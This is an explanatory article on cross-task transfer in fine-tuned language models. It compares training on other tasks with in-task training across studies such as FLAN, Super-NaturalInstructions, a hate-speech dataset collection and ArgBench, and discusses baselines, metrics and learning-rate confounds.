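# Cross-task transfer in fine-tuned large language models: when other tasks can replace in-task training data

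## What is compared when other tasks stand in for in-task data?

Cross-task transfer is the change in a language model's performance on one task after training only on examples of other tasks. It matters when a task has no labelled data. For example, a hospital that wants to sort incident reports by cause may have no sorted reports, while public datasets for summarising news or classifying reviews are free to download. The target task is the one used for the final test, and the source tasks are those that supply the training examples. In-task training means fine-tuning on examples of the target task itself, usually from the same dataset as the test, and its results are the baseline that cross-task transfer has to match. Training on source tasks can also make a model worse at the target task, which is called negative transfer.

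Researchers often measure cross-task transfer with a leave-one-task-out design, in which they train a model on every available task except the target and then test it on the target. The target may be a classification task, where the answer comes from a fixed set of labels, or a generation task, where the answer is free text such as a summary or a counterargument.

### Adapting a model to a task

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it adjusts its parameters to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, over a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of an input and a desired answer. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes the usual loss as the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens c₁, c₂ and so on:

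loss = −Σⱼ log P(cⱼ | input, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁)

The loss is summed over the tokens of the answer, not those of the input. If the right answer to a question about an argument's stance is the single token "con", the loss is 0.69 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it gives it 0.9. A counterargument of 200 tokens contributes 200 such terms, so fine-tuning on a generation task also trains the model on the wording, length and tone of the answers in the dataset.

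The input normally opens with an instruction that plainly describes the task and often lists the permitted labels. Instructions give a model information about a task that was absent from its training. Shi recounts that early work on instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased this way, found better performance on unseen tasks. Natural Instructions, one of the early collections, held 61 tasks and 193,000 examples.

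Many of the experiments train with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the pretrained weights and train two small matrices beside them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 16, the two added matrices have 131,072 in total, under 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained one before the first training step. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method shrank the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A researcher comparing ten training sets therefore needs to store only one base model and ten small sets of added matrices.

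A prompt can also include solved cases before the new input. These in-context examples don't change the model's parameters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a task. When the test data resembled the training data, the fine-tuned model without in-context examples generally outperformed the original model with them, except on sentiment classification, which Llama-2 already did well. But in-context examples of the target task are still labelled target data, even if there are only four. If only one of the compared conditions includes such examples, some of the difference attributed to training comes from the prompt.

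### Task, domain and dataset

The task is what the model is instructed to do, the domain is what the text is about, and a dataset is one collection of examples with its own labelling rules and style. In sentiment classification, the task is to decide whether a text is positive or negative, and the domain might be blenders or restaurants. The dataset's rules determine how a lukewarm review is labelled. Yang and colleagues turned Yelp star ratings into two labels with a cut at 3.5 stars. A model trained on a dataset that counts three stars as positive would be marked wrong on every three-star review in the Yelp data, even though it had not misunderstood the sentiment. Labelling rules also differ in argumentation research. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 46 argumentation tasks, includes two datasets for rating arguments, one with three grades and the other with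 six.

In-task training data normally shares its task, domain and dataset with the test data, while data from source tasks may share none of these. If in-task training scores ten points higher, the gap alone doesn't show how many of those points come from matching the task rather than the domain or dataset.

Keeping the task and changing the dataset can help show whether the in-task advantage comes from the task or the dataset. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2 to summarise news articles from the XSum collection, then tested it on less similar collections, CNN/Daily Mail and PeerRead. The fine-tuned model did worse than the original on these, and the same happened with question generation. In paraphrase detection, and in judging whether one sentence follows from another, the fine-tuned models beat the original on unfamiliar datasets. So at least some of the in-task advantage on generation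 tasks probably comes from the dataset. The study used a single model and a single learning rate, so it is hard to say how much.

The opposite design keeps the texts and changes the task. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) covers eight task types on a common corpus. The researchers withhold one type as the target and train on sets of the others, using the same data split and scoring rule throughout. They also run experiments on another corpus, but because the amount of training data and the size of the documents change too, they treat the effects in these runs as less well resolved.

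### Three conditions and the recovered share

A fair comparison needs three scores for the same model on the same test set. S_zero is the zero-shot baseline, measured before the fine-tuning under study, with an instruction but no examples in the prompt. S_other is the score after training only on source tasks, and S_target is the score after in-task training. S_other and S_target are hard to interpret without S_zero. Suppose a model scores 55 after training on other tasks and 60 after in-task training. If its baseline was 20, training on other tasks raised the score by 35 points, compared with 40 for in-task training. If its baseline was 58, training on other tasks lowered the score by 3 points.

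The recovered share expresses this as one number, the part of in-task training's gain that the source tasks also achieve:

R = (S_other − S_zero) / (S_target − S_zero)

With an invented baseline of 40, R is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. The table also includes two real cases from Ajjour and colleagues, detecting ad hominem attacks and grading an argument's quality. Both use Qwen3-32b, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and are scored by macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

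| Case | S_zero | S_other | S_target | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40 | 55 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Ad hominem detection | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.895 | −0.31 |
| Argument rating | 0.467 | 0.280 | 0.388 | none (the formula gives 2.37) |

In ad hominem detection, in-task training helped and training on other tasks hurt slightly, so R is negative. Argument rating shows where the formula breaks down. Both kinds of training left the model below its baseline, and dividing one loss by another yields 2.37, which looks like a triumph for the other tasks. R has a meaning only where in-task training beats the baseline. Above 1, it then means that the source tasks did better than the target's own data, which is possible, since in-task training is a reference point and no ceiling. (The two real cases carry a caveat: the zero-shot runs used 16-bit numbers and the fine-tuned models 4-bit ones, so some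 of the difference may be rounding.)

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment analysis and machine translation. Fine-tuning on the first task generally lowered the model's score on the second below its pretrained level. Each model was fine-tuned on only one task, so the result is a poor guide to broad mixtures of source tasks.

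R also becomes unstable when its denominator, the gain from in-task training, is small. A one-point change in S_other moves R by 0.05 if that gain is 20 points, but by 0.5 if it is 2 points.

How to interpret R depends on the zero-shot baseline. Yang and colleagues left this baseline out of some generation tests because the original Llama-2 struggled with the task even when the prompt explained it. When the baseline is that low, source tasks can produce a high R largely by teaching the model to answer in a usable form. Fine-tuning can also cause format specialisation, where the model keeps giving the kind of output it was trained on regardless of the prompt. Models sold as assistants have already been instruction-tuned on many tasks, so their zero-shot score includes earlier cross-task transfer. A low R for such a model may only mean that further tasks had little left to add.

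### What the scores measure

For classification, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of right answers. Accuracy can be high even when a model ignores rare labels. If one of ten comments is a personal attack, a model that always answers "no attack" has an accuracy of 0.9. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of a label's uses that are right and recall (R) is the share of its true cases that the model found. In this example, "no attack" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. The F1 for "attack" is 0, so macro F1 is 0.47.

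Macro F1 can also refer to a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the labels before combining them. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5, and they constructed a case in which the same predictions score 0.02 under one and 0.50 under the other. Many published evaluations have used the second formula, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), so macro F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable.

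Generation tasks have no single right answer, so automatic metrics measure similarity to a reference text, usually written by a person. ROUGE counts shared words or word sequences. If the reference is "the council cut bus fares in June" and the model writes "the council raised bus fares in June", six of the reference's seven words appear in the output. ROUGE-1 recall, which counts single words, is therefore 0.86. ROUGE-2 recall, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, is four out of six, or 0.67. The output gets these scores even though it is false. "Public transport became cheaper this summer" would score 0 on both, although it is roughly true.

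*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is meant to fix this by comparing meanings. It uses a pretrained model to turn each token into a vector that depends on its context. It then matches each reference token to the most similar output token and averages the similarities to get recall. Matching in the other direction gives precision, and F1 combines the two. For example, suppose the reference is "foreign cars" and the output is "imported cars". If the similarity is 0.80 between "foreign" and "imported", 0.96 between the two uses of "cars", and lower for the other pairs (all invented numbers), the score is 0.88. Plain word matching would give 0.5.

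Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range because even unrelated sentences score fairly high. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (x − b) / (1 − b), where x is the raw score and b is the average score over a million random sentence pairs. If b were 0.80, a drop from 0.85 to 0.82 would become a drop from 0.25 to 0.10.

A loss of 0.03 can be trivial or large depending on the metric. In zero-shot tests of eleven models, Ajjour and colleagues found average BERTScores between 0.789 and 0.849 on generation tasks, and average macro F1 between 0.226 and 0.556 on reasoning tasks. A loss of 0.03 is half the gap between the worst and best models in BERTScore, but only about a tenth of the gap in macro F1. R helps somewhat because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change it, so raw and rescaled BERTScores give the same value. However, R computed from a word-overlap metric still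 doesn't measure whether the answers are true.

### Training budgets and learning rates

To measure how useful an example from another task is relative to one from the target task, the two training conditions must also have equal numbers of examples and training steps. The number of examples alone can change a score substantially. When Yang and colleagues doubled the training set for paraphrase detection from 2,000 to 4,000 examples, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.2%. A mixture of forty source tasks with 3,000 examples each contains 120,000 examples, against 3,000 for the target task. That comparison is reasonable for someone who wants the best model from whatever data exists, but it does not separate the usefulness of each example from the effect of having forty times as many.

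The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, needs separate tuning for each condition. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, surveyed 64 studies of LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at one fixed rate. They then tuned the rate for plain LoRA and each of nine variants. The best rates differed by up to a factor of ten, but at those rates all the methods performed within 1–2% of one another, so much of the variants' published advantage may have come from the tuning. The experiment varied the method rather than the training data, but the best rate depends on the curvature of the loss, which can also change with the data.

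*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, shows how large the error can be. In one LoRA setting, halving the planned rate raised the score by 1.67 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 5.82. In the invented example above, a 5.82-point loss in the run on other tasks would lower its score from 55 to about 49 and R from 0.75 to 0.46. The same loss in the in-task run would raise R to 1.06, and other tasks would appear to beat the target's own data.

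Tuning must not use the test set. For the source-task run, the learning rate also shouldn't be chosen on labelled validation examples from the target task, because those are in-task data, which this run is supposed to exclude. Ajjour and colleagues avoided this by tuning on a different task, stance classification. However, a learning rate chosen on one task may suit the target badly, and S_other would then be lower than the source data could achieve.

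## How close do models come to in-task performance without in-task examples?

Training on other tasks usually raises a model's score on an unseen task, but on average by much less than in-task training does. In a broad collection of language tasks from 2022, training on other tasks produced about 72% of the gain from in-task training. In a 2026 collection of hate speech tasks, it produced about 30%, with results for single tasks ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Much of the difference comes from how closely the remaining source tasks resemble the target.

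### Holding out a whole kind of task

The strictest test removes every dataset of the target's kind from training. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran this test on LaMDA-PT, Google's pretrained 137-billion-parameter model. They grouped 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one cluster, they fine-tuned it on the others, so the model tested on translation saw no translation examples during fine-tuning. They also removed closely related clusters, such as paraphrase detection when they tested natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

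The fine-tuned model is called FLAN. The table gives its scores on translation in BLEU (overlap with reference translations) and on three datasets for turning facts or keywords into sentences in ROUGE-L (based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference). FLAN's scores are averages over several templates, because choosing the best template would require labelled target data.

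| Target | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, examples in prompt | FLAN, zero-shot | Supervised model | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 0.91 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 45.6 | 0.74 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 0.57 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 0.89 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 39.9 | 0.36 |
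| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 0.94 |
| CommonGen | 3.2 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 54.5 | 0.88 |
| E2E | 4.9 | 41.1 | 37.0 | 56.4 | 0.62 |
| WebNLG | 11.8 | 56.5 | 43.4 | 71.0 | 0.53 |

R is only a rough guide here because the supervised models are dedicated translation systems and, for the last three rows, T5 (an 11-billion-parameter Google model), rather than LaMDA-PT trained on the target.

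These values of R look high, probably because much of what FLAN recovered on these tasks was the ability to recognise what the prompt asked for and answer in the expected form. The second column of scores suggests this. With five solved examples in the prompt, LaMDA-PT went from 11.2 to 31.5 on English to French, so it could already translate, but the zero-shot prompt hadn't elicited that ability. On six of the nine targets, LaMDA-PT with examples beat FLAN without them, by 13 points on WebNLG. English to Romanian has the lowest R, and there LaMDA-PT probably lacked some of the translation skill, since about 90% of its pretraining text was English.

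The gains were smaller on inference. On the three rounds of ANLI, an inference dataset, FLAN scored 47.7, 43.9 and 47.0, against 39.6, 39.9 and 39.3 for LaMDA-PT. This closed a little under half of the gap to the supervised model in the first two rounds. FLAN beat the supervised model in the third, but mainly because that model was weak, scoring only 43.5. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks phrased as unfinished sentences, because those tasks already resemble pretraining and an instruction adds little.

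The gains depended on training with instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on inputs and outputs alone, or put only the dataset's name before each input, performance on held-out clusters was substantially worse. When they repeated the experiment at five model sizes, models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on held-out clusters, but those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion got worse. They tentatively suggested that learning some forty training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model would have room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

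Later results make it unlikely that the threshold is general. By 2022, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on unseen tasks, and the 2026 hate speech experiments found positive average transfer with 4 billion parameters. Those models had different pretraining and source tasks, so it's hard to say which change mattered.

### The gap to models trained on the target tasks

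FLAN's comparison with supervised models mixes the effects of the training data and the model. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) used the same model for cross-task and in-task training. The paper introduced Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks made by splitting the instructions that crowdworkers had received for existing datasets into single steps. Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other twelve, where it scored 32 in ROUGE-L. Separate BART models trained on each test task's own data averaged 66.

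The paper reports no score for BART before fine-tuning, so R has no proper baseline. BART fine-tuned on the same source tasks without instructions scored 13. If that score were used as the baseline instead, R would be 0.36.

The cross-task scores varied by category: 52 for classification, 46 for writing questions, 35 for making small changes to a text, 25 each for writing right answers and writing wrong answers, and 7 for verification. The specialists' 66 is an average over all categories, so the gap in each one is unknown. Verification was at a particular disadvantage because the test set includes two tasks from every category and the collection has only two verification tasks, which left none for training.

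Mishra and colleagues also left whole categories of tasks out of training. BART scored 17 on question writing when all question-writing tasks were removed, compared with 46 when eleven of them remained. The drop for answer writing was smaller, from 25 to 19. The two designs use different test tasks, so these differences aren't exact, but the drop in question writing is too large for that alone to explain. A model can therefore look good on an "unseen task" mainly because it has trained on closely related ones.

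Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, enlarged the collection to 1,616 tasks. They chose twelve categories for testing and removed from training every task built from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks in English. They trained T5 on the 757 training tasks to produce Tk-Instruct. For an upper bound, they trained T5 on 1,000 examples of each of the 119 test tasks, none of which were in the test set.

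| Model | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the output of an example in the prompt | 28.5 |
| T5, adapted to continue text (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks (11 billion) | 74.3 |

T5 scored 30.2. Tk-Instruct improved on that by 31.8 points and in-task training by 44.1, so Tk-Instruct achieved 72% of the in-task gain (R = 0.72). Tk-Instruct outscored the other models without in-task training in every category, but still scored well below in-task training. The gap was wider on 35 tasks in other languages, where a multilingual Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 and in-task training scored 94.0.

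Every prompt included two solved examples of the target task, so someone with no examples should expect lower scores than those in the table. In an analysis with 3-billion-parameter models, the score was 54.3 when models were trained and tested with the task definition and two examples, and 45.0 with the definition alone. T5's baseline is also barely above the score for copying an example's output, so some of the gain may come from learning the output format.

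More examples of the same source tasks would probably not have closed the gap. The score kept rising as tasks were added, but it stopped rising at about 64 examples per task. Across 757 tasks, that is roughly 48,000 examples, fewer than half of the 119,000 used for the upper bound.

T0's low score is a reason not to generalize from results on one set of instructions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many datasets with a variety of prompts, and reported strong performance on tasks held out from training, often better than that of models many times its size. On the 119 tasks, however, T0 gained only 2 points over T5, an R of 0.05. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was the style of their instructions, which are longer and come with examples. If so, T0 had learned to handle new tasks only when they were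 described in a familiar way.

### Leaving out one hate speech dataset at a time

These early studies started from models with little or no instruction tuning. Someone choosing a model in 2026 would start from one that already follows instructions, so the question is what other datasets add to it. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) provide a direct comparison in one field, hate speech. They converted 36 English datasets into a shared instruction-and-answer format, with about 650,000 training examples and 61 subtasks. Most are classification tasks, from yes/no questions about whether a post is hateful to choices among many kinds of abuse. A few require free text, such as a reply that counters a hateful message. They then created HIPPO by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in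 4 bits.

Nine of the datasets also have test sets, which together hold 17 tasks. For each of the nine, the researchers trained one model on all the other datasets and trained Qwen3 on that dataset alone, which is in-task training in the strict sense. The full HIPPO model was trained on all the datasets, including the target. The table therefore gives R twice, once with the single-dataset Qwen3 model as the upper reference and once with the full HIPPO model. Scores are macro F1 or a similar average for classification, an overlap score for ToxicSpans, and a combined score for tone, preserved meaning and fluency for ParaDetox.

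| Task | Equivalent left in training? | Zero-shot | Dataset left out | Own data only | All data | R (own data) | R (all data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | | | | | | | |
| AMI18 A | yes | 59.8 | 78.4 | 74.8 | 81.0 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| EDOS A | yes | 66.7 | 76.0 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| HASOC19 A | yes | 71.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 76.7 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| HASOC19 B | yes | 31.2 | 52.0 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
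| HASOC19 C | yes | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.3 | 52.8 | none | none |
| HatEval19 A | yes | 58.1 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | none | none |
| HateXplain | yes | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| OffensEval20 A | yes | 80.8 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| OffensEval20 B | yes | 72.8 | 66.2 | 62.3 | 66.2 | none | none |
| OffensEval20 C | yes | 43.0 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| AMI18 B | in part | 41.6 | 42.1 | 64.3 | 73.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
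| HatEval19 B | in part | 33.3 | 29.3 | 77.8 | 80.0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| EDOS B | no | 37.9 | 43.4 | 65.5 | 71.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| EDOS C | no | 20.2 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 51.8 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Jigsaw | no | 59.2 | 70.1 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| **Generation** | | | | | | | |
| ToxicSpans | yes | 22.1 | 42.3 | 63.1 | 64.3 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ParaDetox | no | 48.0 | 46.4 | 65.2 | 64.8 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
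| **Average of all 17** | | 50.4 | 56.4 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning on the other datasets added 6 points on average, and fine-tuning on the full mixture added 20. Eleven of the 17 tasks improved when their own dataset was left out, and six got worse. The average of 56.4 is close to the 55.3 that OpenAI's GPT5-mini scored without fine-tuning.

The averages combine two very different groups of tasks. Edman and colleagues marked the tasks for which no equivalent, or only a partial one, remained in the training data. On the five marked classification tasks, other datasets added an average of 4 points, compared with 33 for the full mixture, an R of 0.12. On the seven unmarked classification tasks where R is defined, other datasets added 14 out of 19 points, an R of 0.72. The second figure excludes three unmarked tasks on which in-task training lowered performance. Including their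 losses reduces R to 0.56, still far above 0.12.

Leaving out one dataset is therefore a much easier test than leaving out a kind of task. When AMI18, a misogyny dataset, was left out, many other datasets still taught the model to decide whether a tweet is abusive. The model scored 78.4 on that task without AMI18's data and 74.8 with it. The same happened on OffensEval20 C. The marked tasks also tend to have finer categories, which may be harder to learn from other datasets regardless, so the lack of an equivalent task may not explain the whole difference.

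In EDOS B, models classify sexist text into one of four categories, including "derogation" and "animosity". The dataset's creators decided where to draw the line between those two, and models don't learn that distinction from the other datasets. Qwen3 scored 37.9 without training, 43.4 after training on the other datasets, and 65.5 with EDOS's own data, while GPT5-mini scored 41.9. AMI18 B and HatEval19 B follow the same pattern, with GPT5-mini scoring 44.4 and 35.0. On EDOS C, however, GPT5-mini scored 41.0 and the smaller Qwen3 scored 27.6, so a better general model can replace some of the in-task data on that task.

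The failures on unmarked tasks also suggest that differences in labelling rules matter. HatEval19 B, HASOC19 C and OffensEval20 B all involve deciding whether a text is targeted, but HatEval19 counts only attacks on individuals, while HASOC19 also includes attacks on groups. About 51% of the HatEval19 training examples are targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. A model that learns from HASOC19 and OffensEval20 that most abuse is targeted will make many mistakes on HatEval19. Edman and colleagues suggest putting the definitions and annotation guidelines into the prompt, though they did not test this and had no guidelines for many of the datasets. If it worked, it would provide some of the advantage of in-task training without any labelled examples from the task.

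HASOC19 C and OffensEval20 B are odd because even in-task training lowered the score. Class imbalance may be the cause here too. On a test set split 85 to 15, always predicting the more common label gives a macro F1 of about 46, and the trained models scored not far above that on HASOC19 C, at 52.3 and 52.8.

Only two of the tasks involve generation, and their results differ. In ToxicSpans, the model has to copy out the toxic parts of a text, and R is about 0.5. HateXplain, which stayed in the training data, includes the similar task of picking out the words that justify a label. In ParaDetox, the model has to rewrite a toxic sentence politely. No other task in the collection requires this, and transfer was slightly negative. These results fit the pattern of the classification tasks and give little reason to think that generation itself is the obstacle to transfer. *ArgBench* offers a wider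 range of tasks for testing this.

Poor formatting probably explains less of HIPPO's gains than of FLAN's. Edman and colleagues corrected for variants such as "Yes." in place of "yes" before scoring the zero-shot answers, and they found no prompt with solved examples that did as well as the plain instruction. But they used a single unoptimised prompt for each task, and a better one would raise the baseline. They also report no measure of variation between training runs, so small differences in R mean little.

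Adding data from other tasks to in-task data improved performance on most tasks in this experiment. HIPPO, the combined model, averaged 70.3, against 68.0 for the individually trained models, and did better on 14 of the 17 tasks. The largest improvement was on AMI18 B, from 64.3 to 73.4. Its categories "discredit" and "dominance" roughly correspond to EDOS's "derogation" and "animosity", and the combined model confused them less often. EDOS and the other datasets had barely helped on this task without AMI18's own data, but EDOS became useful once the model also had examples of how AMI18 applies its labels.

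Model size mattered mainly for the smallest models. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on everything averaged only 29.4, often because it failed to answer yes or no when asked to. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 71.7, only slightly more than HIPPO. This pattern differs greatly from FLAN's, where the apparent threshold was between 8 and 68 billion parameters, although Edman and colleagues ran the leave-one-out test only at 4 billion.

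HIPPO, a fine-tuned Qwen3, was also tested with English instructions and texts in other languages. It had trained on the same tasks, but not in those languages. On classification, it generally did worse than the original Qwen3. A version trained on only 1,000 examples per dataset did better than the main version. On rewriting toxic text, HIPPO did better than the original Qwen3, largely because Qwen3 had often translated the text into English without being asked.

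### Training on a single problem

All these studies used large collections of source tasks. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on material about one problem. Several models write different solutions to the problem, and stronger models write critiques of each solution. In the mathematics experiments, this produced 600 critiques per problem. The model being trained receives the problem and a solution and learns to write the critique. At test time, it has to solve new problems itself.

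They tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three tasks from a hard reasoning benchmark: judging causes, working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (DisambiguationQA), and calculating with times and dates. Each row below shows the results of training on one problem, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training problem from | Causal Understanding | DisambiguationQA | Time Arithmetic |
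|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Causal Understanding | 41.5 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| DisambiguationQA | 34.5 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| Time Arithmetic | 37.0 | 28.3 | 14.0 |

On DisambiguationQA, training on a problem from another task worked as well as training on an in-task problem. The causal problem gave 25.0% accuracy and the in-task problem 24.2% (25.0% in the paper's running text), a difference of at most one of the 120 test questions. The time problem gave 28.3%, but that is only five questions more than the 24.2% in-task result and could easily be chance.

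For causal understanding, the two other problems recovered 60% and 74% of the in-task gain. For time arithmetic, however, the DisambiguationQA problem didn't help at all, and the causal problem raised the score to 9.0%, compared with 14.0% for an in-task problem (R = 0.57).

These shares are high partly because the in-task training used for comparison consists of critiques of a single problem, which can teach the model very little about the range of questions in a task. In-task training on thousands of varied examples might do much better than cross-task training, as it did on most of the hate speech tasks. The low baselines also matter. A model that goes from 5% to 25% after training on critiques of an unrelated problem has probably started using abilities it already had, rather than learned much about pronouns. Wang, Nie and colleagues interpret their results this way, and they found mixed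 effects on models that were already strong at reasoning.

In the original evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 42.2% after training on critiques of one problem. Other researchers evaluated the untrained model more carefully and got a baseline of 32.2%, which cuts the gain from about 15 points to 10.

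## Which argumentation tasks can be learned from the others?

In the *ArgBench* experiment, models trained only on other argumentation tasks came close to in-task training on two of five target tasks: detecting ad hominem attacks (attacks on a person instead of their argument) and rating the quality of an argument. They did clearly worse than in-task training at comparing two arguments, marking the argumentative parts of a text and writing counterarguments. Ajjour and colleagues take this as a hint that skill at judging arguments transfers better than skill at extracting or generating them. But the experiment had only five target tasks, and several of the gaps have other plausible causes.

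### The design of the experiment

The benchmark's 46 tasks come from 33 existing datasets. Ajjour and colleagues sorted them into five skills: finding arguments and their parts in a text, known as argument mining (16 tasks); assessing an argument's perspective (6); assessing its quality (9); analysing its reasoning (5); and generating arguments (10). The tasks also differ in the form of answer: 30 are classification tasks, 10 are generation tasks, and six are segmentation tasks, in which the model splits a document into spans and labels each one.

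The experiment used one randomly chosen target task from each skill and eight open-weight, instruction-tuned models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned twice per target, once on the target's own training set and once on the other tasks. Both runs used LoRA at rank 16 with weights stored in 4 bits. Each task contributed at most 3,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

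The paper is inconsistent about the number of source tasks. The results section gives 45, which is every task except the target. But according to the description of the split, all five targets and a stance classification task used for validation were held out, which leaves 40 for training. Ajjour and colleagues' code repository also describes holding out five tasks and training on the rest, and the paper's appendix lists one learning rate per model for all five targets. So they probably trained each model once, on about 40 tasks, and tested it on all five targets. This changes the interpretation very little, because no two of the targets are much alike.

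Some source datasets are tiny (the corpus of court decisions has 42 documents), but the mixture is many times larger than any target task's own training set, so the two runs train on different amounts of data.

### Scores on the five targets

Each cell below gives the score from in-task training, then the score from training on other tasks. Counterarguments are scored by BERTScore and everything else by macro F1. The models are sorted by their learning rate for training on other tasks, shown in the second column. Scores marked ≈ are calculated from the model's average over the five tasks and may be off by about 0.003.

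| Model | Rate (×10⁻⁵) | Unit segmentation | Argument similarity | Argument rating | Ad hominem detection | Counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4b | 9.8 | 0.235 / 0.134 | 0.480 / 0.447 | 0.381 / 0.451 | 0.876 / 0.879 | 0.801 / 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7b | 9.5 | 0.141 / 0.138 | 0.490 / 0.462 | 0.512 / 0.519 | 0.844 / 0.819 | 0.797 / 0.784 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32b | 8.7 | ≈0.240 / 0.207 | 0.491 / 0.381 | 0.513 / 0.562 | 0.903 / 0.883 | 0.803 / 0.789 |
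| Mistral-22b | 7.1 | 0.270 / 0.167 | 0.636 / 0.468 | 0.554 / 0.529 | 0.912 / 0.890 | 0.825 / 0.791 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-7.6b | 5.9 | 0.198 / 0.173 | 0.445 / 0.250 | 0.562 / 0.477 | 0.872 / 0.818 | 0.791 / 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 4.0 | 0.210 / 0.159 | 0.469 / 0.273 | 0.377 / 0.419 | 0.893 / 0.872 | 0.800 / 0.777 |
| Qwen3-32b | 3.2 | 0.261 / 0.138 | 0.474 / 0.248 | 0.388 / 0.280 | 0.895 / 0.803 | 0.821 / 0.781 |
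| Mistral-7b | 2.9 | ≈0.207 / ≈0.191 | 0.483 / 0.207 | 0.542 / 0.518 | 0.897 / 0.840 | 0.821 / 0.784 |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 | none | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.504 | 0.867 | 0.821 |

Each score comes from a single run with a fixed random seed. With 1,000 test examples and 90% accuracy, the choice of examples alone gives a standard error of about one percentage point, and variation between runs adds to that. DeepSeek-R1-7b's loss of 0.003 on unit segmentation and its gain of 0.007 on argument rating could easily be chance. All eight models lost on unit segmentation, similarity and counterarguments, which is harder to attribute to chance, although their results aren't fully independent because they shared the same source data and test sets.

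In ad hominem detection, Mistral-22b scored 0.912 after in-task training and 0.890 after training on other tasks. The same switch lowered the scores of six other models by between 0.020 and 0.092 and raised Qwen3-4b's by 0.003.

Ajjour and colleagues give no zero-shot baseline next to these results, but their error analysis includes one for two of the eight models on two of the targets. Mistral-22b's baseline for ad hominem detection is 0.522, so other tasks recovered 94% of the in-task gain. Qwen3-32b, as shown earlier, fell below its baseline on this target and on argument rating after training on other tasks. (The caveat about 16-bit and 4-bit weights applies to Mistral too.)

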